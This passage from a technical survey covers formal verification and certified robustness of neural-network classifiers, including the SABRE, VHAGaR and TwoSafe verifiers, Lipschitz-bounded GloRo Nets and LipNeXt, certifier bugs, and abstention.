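They also attacked the distance-estimating network from their car simulation. In more than 1,000 simulated minutes at the proven radius of 2/255, the estimate's error never exceeded the safe limit of 0.14. At 5/255 the error sometimes exceeded that limit, though the car stayed safe. At 10/255, about 17% of simulations reached an unsafe state.

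In 2026, Fukuda and colleagues tightened the inequalities with a verifier called SABRE, which picks a neuron and considers the cases Δ ≥ 0 and Δ ≤ 0 separately. In the first case, l becomes 0 and the inequalities reduce to 0 ≤ Δ_out ≤ Δ, so Δ_out must be 0 when Δ = 0. Earlier verifiers split on whether a ReLU in one copy is on or off. In a small example, an on/off split bounded the output change between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the sign of Δ narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15. SABRE estimates which split will help most and keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

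Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. They first ran an existing verifier that does no splitting, then tried SABRE and two versions of on/off splitting on the remaining problems. The table gives results for the better of these two versions.

| Network | Neurons | Problems | Solved without splitting | Also solved by on/off splits | Also solved by SABRE |
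|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE solved 204 problems that the existing verifier could not, bringing the total to 319, or 39% of the problems. When it chose neurons at random, it added only 116. On CIFAR-10, SABRE did worse than on/off splitting at the smallest radius, 1/256, but better at 3/256. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the poor result to the large number of ReLUs in that network that could be either on or off.

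Although the image problems are called global, each one covers only images whose pixels all lie within a small distance, from 2/256 to 12/256, of those in one chosen image. SABRE's results on a network with 9,518 neurons are therefore not directly comparable with the result for 5,824 neurons, which covers all images.

### Finding the smallest margin threshold

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built a verifier, VHAGaR, to find the smallest margin threshold that protects a label. It searches for the largest margin at which some perturbation still changes the label. Each counterexample with a higher margin raises the lower bound on the threshold, and each range of margins that the solver rules out lowers the upper bound. A user can stop the search at any time and still have a guarantee for margins above the current upper bound.

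VHAGaR encodes the problem as a mixed-integer program. Each ReLU in each copy of the network has a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use two techniques to shorten the search.

One method uses dependencies between the two copies of the network. For example, if the perturbation blackens one corner pixel of a 4 by 4 image, a neuron that does not receive that pixel has the same value in both copies, so both copies can share one on/off variable for it. In this example, that applies to three of the four neurons in the first layer. For some other neurons, the program can at least include the constraint that the value in one copy is never larger than in the other.

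The other is an attack on unknown inputs. An ordinary attack looks for a harmful perturbation of a given image. VHAGaR has no given image, so it starts with a set of images with a wide range of margins. It then adjusts the images and the perturbations together, trying both to raise the images' margins and to make the network misclassify the perturbed versions. The best result gives the solver a first lower bound. The solver also uses the on/off values shared by most of the results as hints about where to search.

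On a digit classifier with 540 neurons and a perturbation that covers part of the image, the two bounds met after 72 seconds with these techniques, but were still far apart after ten minutes without them. Across all experiments, with a three-hour limit, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was about 130 times faster.

These gaps are in units of margin. A gap of 1.9 is negligible for the network whose margins reach 147, but it is more than half the full range for the network whose margins never exceed 3.3. Marabou's average gap is larger than any attainable margin, so at least some of its upper bounds were too high to cover any input.

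### Approximating the confidence

A threshold on softmax confidence is harder to check because softmax uses exponentials, while Marabou accepts only functions made of straight pieces. Athavale and colleagues got around this in 2024 by bounding the confidence in terms of the margin m. With n classes and the sigmoid function σ,

$$\sigma\bigl(m - \ln(n-1)\bigr) \;\le\; \text{conf}(x) \;\le\; \sigma(m)$$

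The confidence equals the lower limit when all the other classes are tied, and it approaches the upper limit when all but one of them have very low scores. For the animal picture with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the limits are 0.58 and 0.73, and the true confidence is 0.67. (The paper prints a plus sign before the logarithm, but its error formula requires a minus.) The verifier uses the lower limit and replaces the sigmoid curve with 35 straight segments, which differ from the curve by at most δ = 0.005.

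The approximate confidence can therefore be too low by at most

$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2} + 2\delta$$

The first term of the error is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.50 for ten. Proving a guarantee at threshold τ requires running the check at τ minus the error, which is a stricter test. Athavale and colleagues say this limits their method to two to five classes.

The error can also leave a result undecided. In a fairness test on a three-class network that predicts reoffending, trained on the COMPAS dataset, they proved that changing a person's recorded ethnicity never changes a prediction made with confidence above 0.999. They also found a counterexample with a true confidence of 0.969. For confidence thresholds between those two values, the method cannot determine whether the guarantee holds.

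Their robustness experiments used four networks, each with at most 50 neurons. For the credit-risk network, trained on the German Credit dataset, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. They reported that the networks for income (the Adult dataset), bar exam results (Law School) and reoffending were robust for all confidence values above 0.5, and each check took less than a minute.

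### Halo zonotopes

TwoSafe, the verifier that Athavale and colleagues introduced in 2026, checks confidence guarantees by tracking differences. It represents sets of inputs as zonotopes. In one dimension, a zonotope is a centre plus multiples of symbols such as s₁ and s₂, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Quantities that share a symbol vary together.

To analyse two inputs x and x′ between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, the verifier needs an expression for each input and one for their difference. Several obvious choices fail:

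| x | x′ | x − x′ | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.5s₁ | 0.5 + 0.5s₁ | 0.1s₂ | The inputs are always equal, so it misses all other pairs |
| 0.5 + 0.5s₁ | 0.5 + 0.5s₂ | 0.5s₁ − 0.5s₂ | The difference can be as large as 1 |
| 0.5 + 0.5s₁ | 0.5 + 0.5s₂ | 0.1s₃ | The difference has no link to the inputs, which makes later bounds looser |
| 0.5 + 0.5s₁ | 0.5 + 0.5s₁ + 0.1s₂ | −0.1s₂ | x′ can range from −0.1 to 1.1 |
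| 0.5 + 0.45s₁ + 0.05s₂ | 0.5 + 0.45s₁ + 0.05s₃ | 0.05s₂ − 0.05s₃ | None |

The last row is TwoSafe's encoding. The symbol s₁ moves both inputs together, while s₂ and s₃ shift each one separately by up to 0.05. The possible positions around the shared point form the "halo". For an interval with centre c and half-width r, the general form is

$$x = c + \left(r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)s_1 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}s_2, \qquad x' = c + \left(r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)s_1 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}s_3$$

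Athavale and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that this produces exactly the pairs that lie in the interval and differ by at most ε. For example, s₁ = 0.433, s₂ = −0.1 and s₃ = 0.1 give 0.69 and 0.70, the pair on either side of the boundary in the one-feature classifier. With several features, each gets its own three symbols.

TwoSafe then calculates what each layer does to both inputs and to their difference. It computes linear steps exactly and adds a new symbol for the approximation error at each ReLU that could be either on or off. Finally, it checks every pair of different labels. A prediction with confidence above τ must have a margin of at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. The symmetric guarantee holds if no two outputs with different labels can both have this margin. The one-sided guarantee holds if the first output can't have this margin when the labels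 differ.

If TwoSafe finds a possible violation, it runs the network to see whether the violation is real. If it isn't, TwoSafe splits the range of one symbol in half and tries again. Cutting the input range in half instead would be unsound, because it would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

### What TwoSafe proved

The experiments covered four networks, with a limit of two hours for each check:

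- **Law:** the bar exam network from 2024, with 4 inputs, 7 ReLUs and 2 classes.
- **LHC:** a particle classifier used at CERN, with 16 inputs, 80 ReLUs and 5 classes.
- **ACAS Xu:** the collision avoidance network, with 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 classes.
- **HAR:** a network that recognises activities such as walking from wearable sensors, with 561 inputs, 500 ReLUs and 6 classes.

| Network | ε | τ | One-sided guarantee | Symmetric guarantee |
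|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.6 | Proof, 1 s | Proof, 2 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 and 0.7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proof, 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proof, 0.7 s | Proof, 38 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proof, 2 s | Proof, 5 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Proof, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proof, 6,742 s | Proof, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proof, 182 s | Proof, 146 s |
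| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 | Proof, 1–2 s | Proof, 6–12 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | Out of memory | Timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | Timeout | Timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proof, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proof, 3 s | Proof, 7 s |

The Marabou-based verifier from 2024 gave correct answers only for Law. On the other networks it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples.

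Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. HAR has the most inputs and ReLUs, yet none of TwoSafe's HAR proofs needed splitting. This is probably partly because the network's developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. ACAS Xu has fewer ReLUs but six layers of them, and its symmetric proof at τ = 0.6 required 168,798 splits.

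The radii are small. HAR's inputs run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.001 is 1/2000 of a sensor's range and ε = 0.01 is 1/200. At ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, the counterexample is a real pair of inputs that the network labels differently, both with confidence above 60%.

### Which proofs could be trivial?

TwoSafe found no ACAS Xu input with confidence above τ, and with five classes it's quite possible that no input reaches even 0.6. TwoSafe checked only the centres of its zonotopes, but if it tested a centre after each of its many thousands of splits, finding no confident input would be fairly strong evidence that they are rare or absent. The proofs also cover only a small part of the input space, since two of the five input variables vary by just 0.05 and a third by 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1.

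The German Credit result from 2024 has a clearer problem, which is that its proof may be vacuous. Athavale and colleagues state that above a confidence of 0.75, the network is robust for all input distances. At a distance that spans the whole input space, the one-sided guarantee requires a confident input to have the same label as every other input. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network assigns both labels. If the guarantee holds at all distances, no input can have confidence above 0.75, so the guarantee applies to no inputs.

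Even if the proofs "above 0.5" used a τ of exactly 0.5, they establish the guarantee for the two-class Adult and Law School networks only where true confidence is above 0.51, because the straight segments introduce an error of up to 0.01. These networks can therefore still have a decision boundary. A guarantee for all true confidence above 0.5 would give them the naive property, and their labels would have to be constant along every chain of allowed steps. For the three-class COMPAS network, the error is larger, and the soundness theorem as stated covers only confidence above about 0.67.

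The reported accuracies suggest that the two-class networks may give everyone the same label. The Adult network is right 77% of the time and the Law School network 94%. In the standard versions of these datasets, about 76% of people earn no more than $50,000 and about 95% of law graduates pass the bar. A classifier that always returned the more common label would therefore be about as accurate, and it would be robust for every ε and τ. Athavale and colleagues don't report how often each network returns each label, so this is an inference. Counting the labels on the test set would be an easy first check and would also help in interpreting TwoSafe's proofs for Law, which use the same benchmark network.

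### How far are these networks from deployed models?

Some deployed networks are already small enough to check. Athavale and colleagues describe LHC and HAR as in active use. Both are small because they run on hardware with tight limits on time, memory or power.

Most modern image classifiers are far too large for these methods. ResNet-50, a widely used design from 2015, computes about 9 million ReLU outputs for a single photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. That is about 18,000 times as many as HAR, and about 1,600 times as many as the largest network for which Wang and colleagues calculated a tolerance. Large language models are even larger, with billions of weights.

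## How does permission to abstain make a guarantee at every input possible?

Verifiers search a trained network for violations, which limits them to small networks. Leino and colleagues instead build a network that cannot violate its guarantee, so checking an input takes hardly longer than classifying it. The network has an extra output, ⊥, for declining to give a label.

### The definition

An abstaining classifier F is globally robust with radius ε if

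$$\forall x, x' \in X:\quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x') \ \text{ or }\ F(x) = \bot \ \text{ or }\ F(x') = \bot$$

Two inputs within ε of each other must have the same label unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. This can hold at every input if the region where the classifier abstains separates differently labeled inputs by more than ε, so that no chain can cross it in a single step.

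With ε = 0.1, the one-feature classifier meets the definition if it abstains between 0.645 and 0.745. It then outputs 0, 0, 0, ⊥ and 1 for the inputs 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and no two neighbours conflict.

A classifier that always abstains also meets the definition for every ε. Leino and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on training to keep the network useful. Such a classifier scores zero on verified robust accuracy, so that metric reveals the problem. Some abstention is still unavoidable because the isoperimetric bound sets a minimum size for the gap between labels.

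### The extra score

Leino and colleagues call their construction a GloRo Net. It starts with an ordinary network and an upper bound K_i on the Lipschitz constant of each score f_i. Suppose class j has the highest score at x. The GloRo Net computes one more score,

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\bigl\{\, f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon \,\bigr\}$$

and returns j only if f_j(x) is higher than y⊥. Otherwise it returns ⊥. Within ε of x, the score of a rival class i can rise by at most K_i·ε, and the leader's score can fall by at most K_j·ε. The formula adds both amounts to the rival's score, so y⊥ shows how close the most dangerous rival could come.

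Take the animal picture with scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, and suppose the Lipschitz bounds are 1, 1.5 and 5. Dog then contributes 1 + 2.5ε and fox contributes 0 + 6ε:

| ε | Dog | Fox | y⊥ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 1.25 | Cat |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 1.80 | 1.80 | Cat |
| 0.35 | 1.88 | 2.10 | 2.10 | ⊥ |

At ε = 0.35 the network abstains because of fox, which has the lowest score but whose score can change fastest. The network could still answer "cat" at any radius below 2/6, or about 0.33. We can call this limit the picture's certified radius.

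The construction is the 2η rule with a separate tolerance for each class. As with that rule, bounding the difference between two scores directly is tighter than bounding each score separately. A Lipschitz bound on the difference then replaces K_i + K_j.

Rescaling the scores does not change which inputs the network abstains on, because y⊥ scales with the scores.

### What an answer guarantees

Suppose a GloRo Net built for radius ε answers j at x. Then for any x′ within ε and any other class i,

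$$f_i(x') \;\le\; f_i(x) + K_i\varepsilon \;\le\; y_\bot - K_j\varepsilon \;<\; f_j(x) - K_j\varepsilon \;\le\; f_j(x')$$

Class j therefore still has the highest score at x′, so the underlying classifier is locally robust at x. In the example with ε = 0.3, cat's score stays at or above 1.7, while dog can reach at most 1.45 and fox at most 1.5.

The guarantee applies to the underlying classifier, because the GloRo Net itself may switch to ⊥. Suppose a perturbation within 0.3 changes the scores to 1.8, 1.3 and 0.6. Cat still has the highest score, but fox now contributes 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 to y⊥, which exceeds cat's 1.8, so the network abstains.

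A network built for radius ε/2 meets the global definition at radius ε. Let x and x′ be within ε of each other, and suppose the network labels one c and the other c′. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The underlying classifier is locally robust at x with radius ε/2, so it gives the midpoint the label c. By the same argument from x′, it gives the midpoint the label c′. The midpoint has only one label, so c and c′ are the same. The midpoint need not be a valid image, because the Lipschitz bounds hold for any list of numbers. The argument fails under Hamming distance, because two inputs that differ in one feature have no point halfway between them.

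Building for ε/2 makes the gap half as wide as building for ε, but it protects users less. The one-feature classifier built for ε/2 = 0.05 abstains on the training input 0.7, whose correct label is 1. If an attacker moves that input to 0.62, a change of 0.08, the classifier outputs 0. This doesn't violate the definition at ε = 0.1, since one of the two outputs is ⊥, but the user gets a wrong label instead of an abstention.

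A network built for the full ε = 0.1 abstains from 0.595 to 0.795, which includes 0.62. Whenever it answers, the underlying classifier gives that label to every input the attacker could have started from. Published accuracies at a radius ε normally refer to this stricter version, because they count inputs at which the classifier is locally robust with radius ε.

### Training

Any network can be given a ⊥ output after training, but an ordinary one would then abstain almost all the time, because its scores are too steep, or at least the available bounds on their steepness are too high. Leino and colleagues computed an upper bound of about 12 million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

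They therefore include ⊥ in training. The usual target for a picture is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. They add another 0 for ⊥, so abstaining never counts as correct, and then train with a standard loss. The network can reduce the loss by widening the margin or by lowering the Lipschitz bounds, which are part of the y⊥ formula. Their better results often came from a loss with two terms:

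$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\bar f(x) \,\|\, f(x)\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss for the correct label y. In the second, f̄ is the network with its ⊥ score, and D_KL measures how much adding that score changes the output probabilities. The number λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

For the trained CIFAR-10 network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gave an upper bound of 15.8 on the network's own constant. A search for steep places found a slope of 11.0, so the true constant is between 11.0 and 15.8. If the bound could be lowered to 11.0, verified robust accuracy would rise from 58% to about 64%.

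### Is one constant for the whole input space enough?

A global Lipschitz constant depends on where the classifier's function is steepest, even if no real image is near that point. A local constant only has to hold in the ball around one input, so it can be much smaller and allow a larger certified radius. But it has to be recomputed for each input, while the global constant can be computed once and reused.

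Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, using the global constant need not reduce the number of inputs that can be certified. Suppose a two-class classifier can be certified with local constants at every input in a finite set S. Then another classifier exists that gives those inputs the same labels and can be certified at all of them with its global constant.

The proof constructs that classifier. It divides the space into Voronoi cells, each containing the points closest to one member of S. It keeps only the walls between cells whose members have different labels, and these walls form the new decision boundary. The new score at x is

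$$g(x) = \pm\,\frac{d(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

where d(x) is the distance to the nearest of these walls and the sign gives the label. Moving x by some distance changes d(x) by at most that distance, so the global Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1/ε.

We still need to show that every member of S is more than ε from the boundary. Any point on a wall is equally far from the two members of S on either side of it, and no other member is closer. Those two have different labels and are both locally robust, so they are more than 2ε apart, and the point on the wall is more than ε from each. (The printed proof has ε instead of 2ε for the distance between the two members, which would give only half the distance required.) The score of every member of S is therefore above 1 or below −1, which is enough to certify it.

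For the five training inputs of the one-feature classifier, the construction puts the boundary at 0.55, which gives 0.4 and 0.7 the largest radius they can both have.

The theorem's new classifier copies the label of the nearest member of S, so it may do badly on new images. The theorem also does not show that training will find such a function, or that anyone can compute a tight bound on its constant. In experiments, however, GloRo Nets reached a verified robust accuracy of 58.4% on CIFAR-10, against 51.3% for an earlier method that trained with local bounds. Good local bounds might still help, because the average slope found near test images was only 3.7, far below the global bound of 15.8.

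### Accuracy since 2021

In 2021, the GloRo Net for MNIST had a verified robust accuracy of 95.7% at an L2 radius of 0.3 and 62.8% at 1.58. Checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and gives a guarantee with a small chance of error, took more than ten hours.

Accuracy has since improved considerably. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled networks with a known Lipschitz constant up to two billion parameters. Most of the networks' layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so multiplying the constants of many such layers doesn't inflate the bound.

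Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation. LipNeXt updates them by small rotations, which take little computation to approximate, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. It also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move some of the features one position sideways, up or down. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

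The table compares results at an L2 radius of 36/255. "Accuracy" counts all inputs that the underlying classifier labels correctly, and "verified" counts only those that are also certified.

| Images | GloRo Net, 2021: accuracy | GloRo Net: verified | LipNeXt, 2026: accuracy | LipNeXt: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | – | 63.6% | 55.2% |
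| Tiny-ImageNet | 35.5% | 22.4% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | – | – | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The difference between the two figures is the share of images on which an abstaining classifier would withhold a correct label. On CIFAR-10, this difference fell from 18.6 to 11.0 percentage points.

Part of the improvement in the two CIFAR results comes from artificial images that Hu and colleagues generated and added to the training set. Without these images, their best verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.2%. Widening the network also helps. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making it four times as wide raised verified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference.

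These radii are small. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by one level out of 256 changes the image by about 55/255 in L2 distance, which is outside the guarantee. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's verified accuracy on the full ImageNet task was 22.4%.

The design also excludes transformers with standard attention layers, the most popular kind of network. Brau and colleagues point out that these layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and say they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

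### When the certifier is wrong

The proofs assume that each K is a true upper bound and that the program computes it correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published GloRo code and found that it guaranteed neither.

Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's behavior and its true Lipschitz constants stayed essentially the same. But a bug made the certification code compute constants that were far too small. The code reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, yet they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified. Someone could exploit this bug by publishing a fragile network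 that appears to be certified.

Another bug certified any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius. The definition requires ⊥ for such an input, because a tie puts it on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. In a third bug, rounding made networks with very small weights appear to have a Lipschitz constant of zero.

Fixing the bugs would still leave a weakness in the method. The code measures how much a layer stretches vectors by the power method, which applies the layer repeatedly to a starting vector and approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the bound is too low and the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the value from above. For a layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, the true value is 2:

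| Step | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Gram iteration estimates a layer's stretching factor as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of its matrix, which is never below the true value. It then replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, whose stretching factor is the square of M's, and takes another square root at the end. Each replacement reduces the overestimate.

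Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier on this basis and proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny. It computes with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors in the certifier itself, though some floating-point issues remain elsewhere. On an MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% certified by the unverified code.

The verified certifier so far handles only simple networks without convolutions. On CIFAR-10 its verified robust accuracy was 35.95%, less than half that of LipNeXt, mostly because the network it checked was much less accurate. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so whether its constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the system.

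### Decision trees

A decision tree has no useful Lipschitz constant because its output jumps at each threshold. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) gives a construction that works for any classifier. It finds a region in which every input provably keeps its label under all allowed perturbations, then returns the usual label inside that region and ⊥ outside it. The resulting classifier meets the global definition because any allowed perturbation of a labelled input leads either to the same label or to ⊥.

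Their example is a tree with two features. If x₁ is at most 10, the label is +1 when x₂ is at most 5 and −1 otherwise. If x₁ is above 10, the switch from +1 to −1 comes at x₂ = 8 instead. An attacker may change one feature by up to 1. The analysis follows all inputs through the tree at once, recording which of them reach each leaf without an attack and which can reach it with one. It finds three places where the label may change:

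- x₁ is at most 10 and x₂ is above 4 but at most 6.
- x₁ is above 10 and x₂ is above 7 but at most 9.
- x₁ is above 9 but at most 11, and x₂ is above 5 but at most 8.

The abstaining tree returns ⊥ in these places. It still labels (12, 7) as +1, but it returns ⊥ at (8, 6) because lowering x₂ to 5 would change the original label of −1.

Many classifiers combine the votes of a large set of trees, and the number of regions to check can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Calzavara and colleagues start with the regions where individual trees are unstable and keep splitting them, discarding each piece on which the combined vote provably stays the same. The analysis can stop at any time. Inputs in the remaining regions get ⊥, so stopping early may leave more inputs without a label, but the guarantee still holds.

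### Attackers who can move a long way

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, consider a different kind of attacker, one that moves a network's last internal representation of an input, a point in a high-dimensional space. In a network with a large Lipschitz constant, a tiny change to an image may move this point very far. They assume the attacker can move it any distance, but only along a random direction or within a random subspace. The correct label stays the same because the image has hardly changed.

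A classifier that must always answer cannot withstand this attacker. However it divides the space among two or more labels, the attacker succeeds with a probability of nearly one half on almost every input in at least one class.

The proof considers a very large ball around the origin. At least one class covers no more than half of it, so a random point in the ball belongs to another class with probability at least one half. If the ball is large enough, centring it on a typical input of the first class instead barely changes its contents. A random point in the ball lies in a random direction from that input, and the attacker can move in that direction until reaching the point. Changing the decision boundary to protect one class leaves another exposed to the same attack.

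Abstention changes the result. Balcan and colleagues use a classifier that finds the nearest training example and returns its label if it is within a distance t. Otherwise it answers "don't know". To get a wrong label, the attacker must now land within t of a training example from another class. Let r be the distance to the nearest such example, m the number of training examples, d the dimension of the space and k the dimension of the attacker's subspace. If t is small enough compared with r, the probability that the attacker can do this is at most

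$$m\left(\frac{c\,t}{r\sqrt{1 - k/d}}\right)^{d-k}$$

for some constant c. The exponent makes this tiny in high dimensions. For example, a random line through a point hits a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 10 away about 6.4% of the time in two dimensions, but only 0.5% of the time in three.

A smaller t makes the classifier safer but also makes it decline more ordinary inputs. The theorem counts only wrong labels as failures, so it doesn't rule out attacks that force the classifier to abstain. An attacker can always get the answer "don't know" by moving the point far enough from all training examples.

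### Forced abstention

GloRo Nets have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Someone who wants to stop a content filter or a sorting machine from working may only need to make it output ⊥.

The construction of a GloRo Net, however, limits which inputs a perturbation can make it abstain on. Changing an input by some distance reduces its certified radius by at most that distance. If the radius is more than 2ε, it is still more than ε after a perturbation of size ε, so a network built for ε does not abstain. In the one-feature classifier built for ε = 0.1, no perturbation of that size can cause abstention when the original input is below 0.494 or above 0.895.

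Comparing verified accuracy at two radii therefore shows how much an attacker could achieve. LipNeXt's verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.7% at 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. If it abstains whenever the certified radius is below 36/255, and faces perturbations of that size, it will still answer correctly on at least 68.6% of test images. The attacker may be able to make it abstain on up to 13.1% of test images, which it would otherwise have answered correctly. Anyone who depends on getting an answer needs the accuracy at twice the attacker's radius.

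### Certified but wrong

A certified label is stable but can still be wrong. For a network that recognises clothing, Tobler and colleagues certified 83.65% of test images at a radius of 0.25, but only 79.54% of all test images were both certified and correct, so about one certified label in twenty was wrong. The network's overall error rate was higher, at 10.9%, so abstaining removed many mistakes as well as unstable answers.

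Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that calling such results "guarantees" can give users a false sense of security. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but does not show whether someone has already tampered with the input. If an attacker changes the one-feature classifier's training input 0.7 to 0.5, the network built for ε = 0.1 returns the wrong label, 0, with a certificate.

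This attack needs a change of 0.2, twice the radius. If the attacker can change an input by at most ε, a certified answer rules out a successful attack, because the underlying classifier would have given the original input the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant under this assumption, but they conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable information to act on. That seems too strong when there is good reason to believe the attacker cannot exceed ε.

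Attackers choose their own perturbations, which need not be small in L2 distance. Even a small rotation of an image can be a large change by that measure. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search, and recommend giving them only to trusted users. That restriction is difficult with a GloRo Net, because each label it returns reveals that the input is certified at radius ε. To hide this, the network would have to return a label even when it should abstain, and users would no longer know which answers the guarantee covers.

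## Can the requirement be limited to regions where data occur?

Most points in an image space look like television static, and few users need a stable label for static. A definition can instead require stability only in a chosen region R, such as the set of recognisable digits. If R has gaps between its classes, a classifier can change its label inside the gaps and keep every label in R stable.

### Two versions and the gaps they need

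A perturbation can carry an input out of R, and the definition has to settle whether that counts. In-region robustness compares only inputs that both lie in R:

$$\forall x, x' \in R:\quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x')$$

Around-region robustness lets the perturbed input land anywhere in the input space X:

$$\forall x \in R,\ \forall x' \in X:\quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x')$$

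Izza and Marques-Silva describe a restriction of the in-region type, in which an input counts only if it satisfies a set of constraints.

By definition, a classifier has in-region robustness exactly when any two inputs in R with different labels are more than ε apart. By the chain criterion, each connected part of R can then have only one label.

Around-region robustness needs twice the gap. If X is convex and distance is L2 or L∞, two inputs in R with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need both labels. A gap this large is also enough for such a classifier to exist. No input is then within ε of two differently labelled parts of R, so the classifier can assign each part's label to every input within ε of it and label the rest arbitrarily.

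For the one-feature classifier, let R consist of the inputs from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 1. In-region robustness holds for every ε below 0.3. Around-region robustness holds only for ε below about 0.0054, because 0.7 is only that far from the boundary at 0.695. At ε = 0.1, the classifier has in-region robustness even though lowering the input from 0.7 to 0.69 changes the label. This change does not violate the definition because 0.69 is outside R.

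### How far apart are image classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance from every image in four collections to the nearest training image of a different class. The last column below gives half the smallest such distance between training images, which is the limit on ε for around-region robustness if R is the training set.

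| Images | Radius typical of experiments | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The typical radii are all below the limits, but two of the datasets needed cleaning first. SVHN contained one image twice with different labels, plus one very noisy image, so Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 training images. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. A single duplicate with two labels reduces the gap to zero, so a classifier that has to reproduce the given labels cannot satisfy either definition for any ε.

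Yang and colleagues also prove that separated classes allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. Building it requires knowing every member of each class, including images nobody has collected, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to train one.

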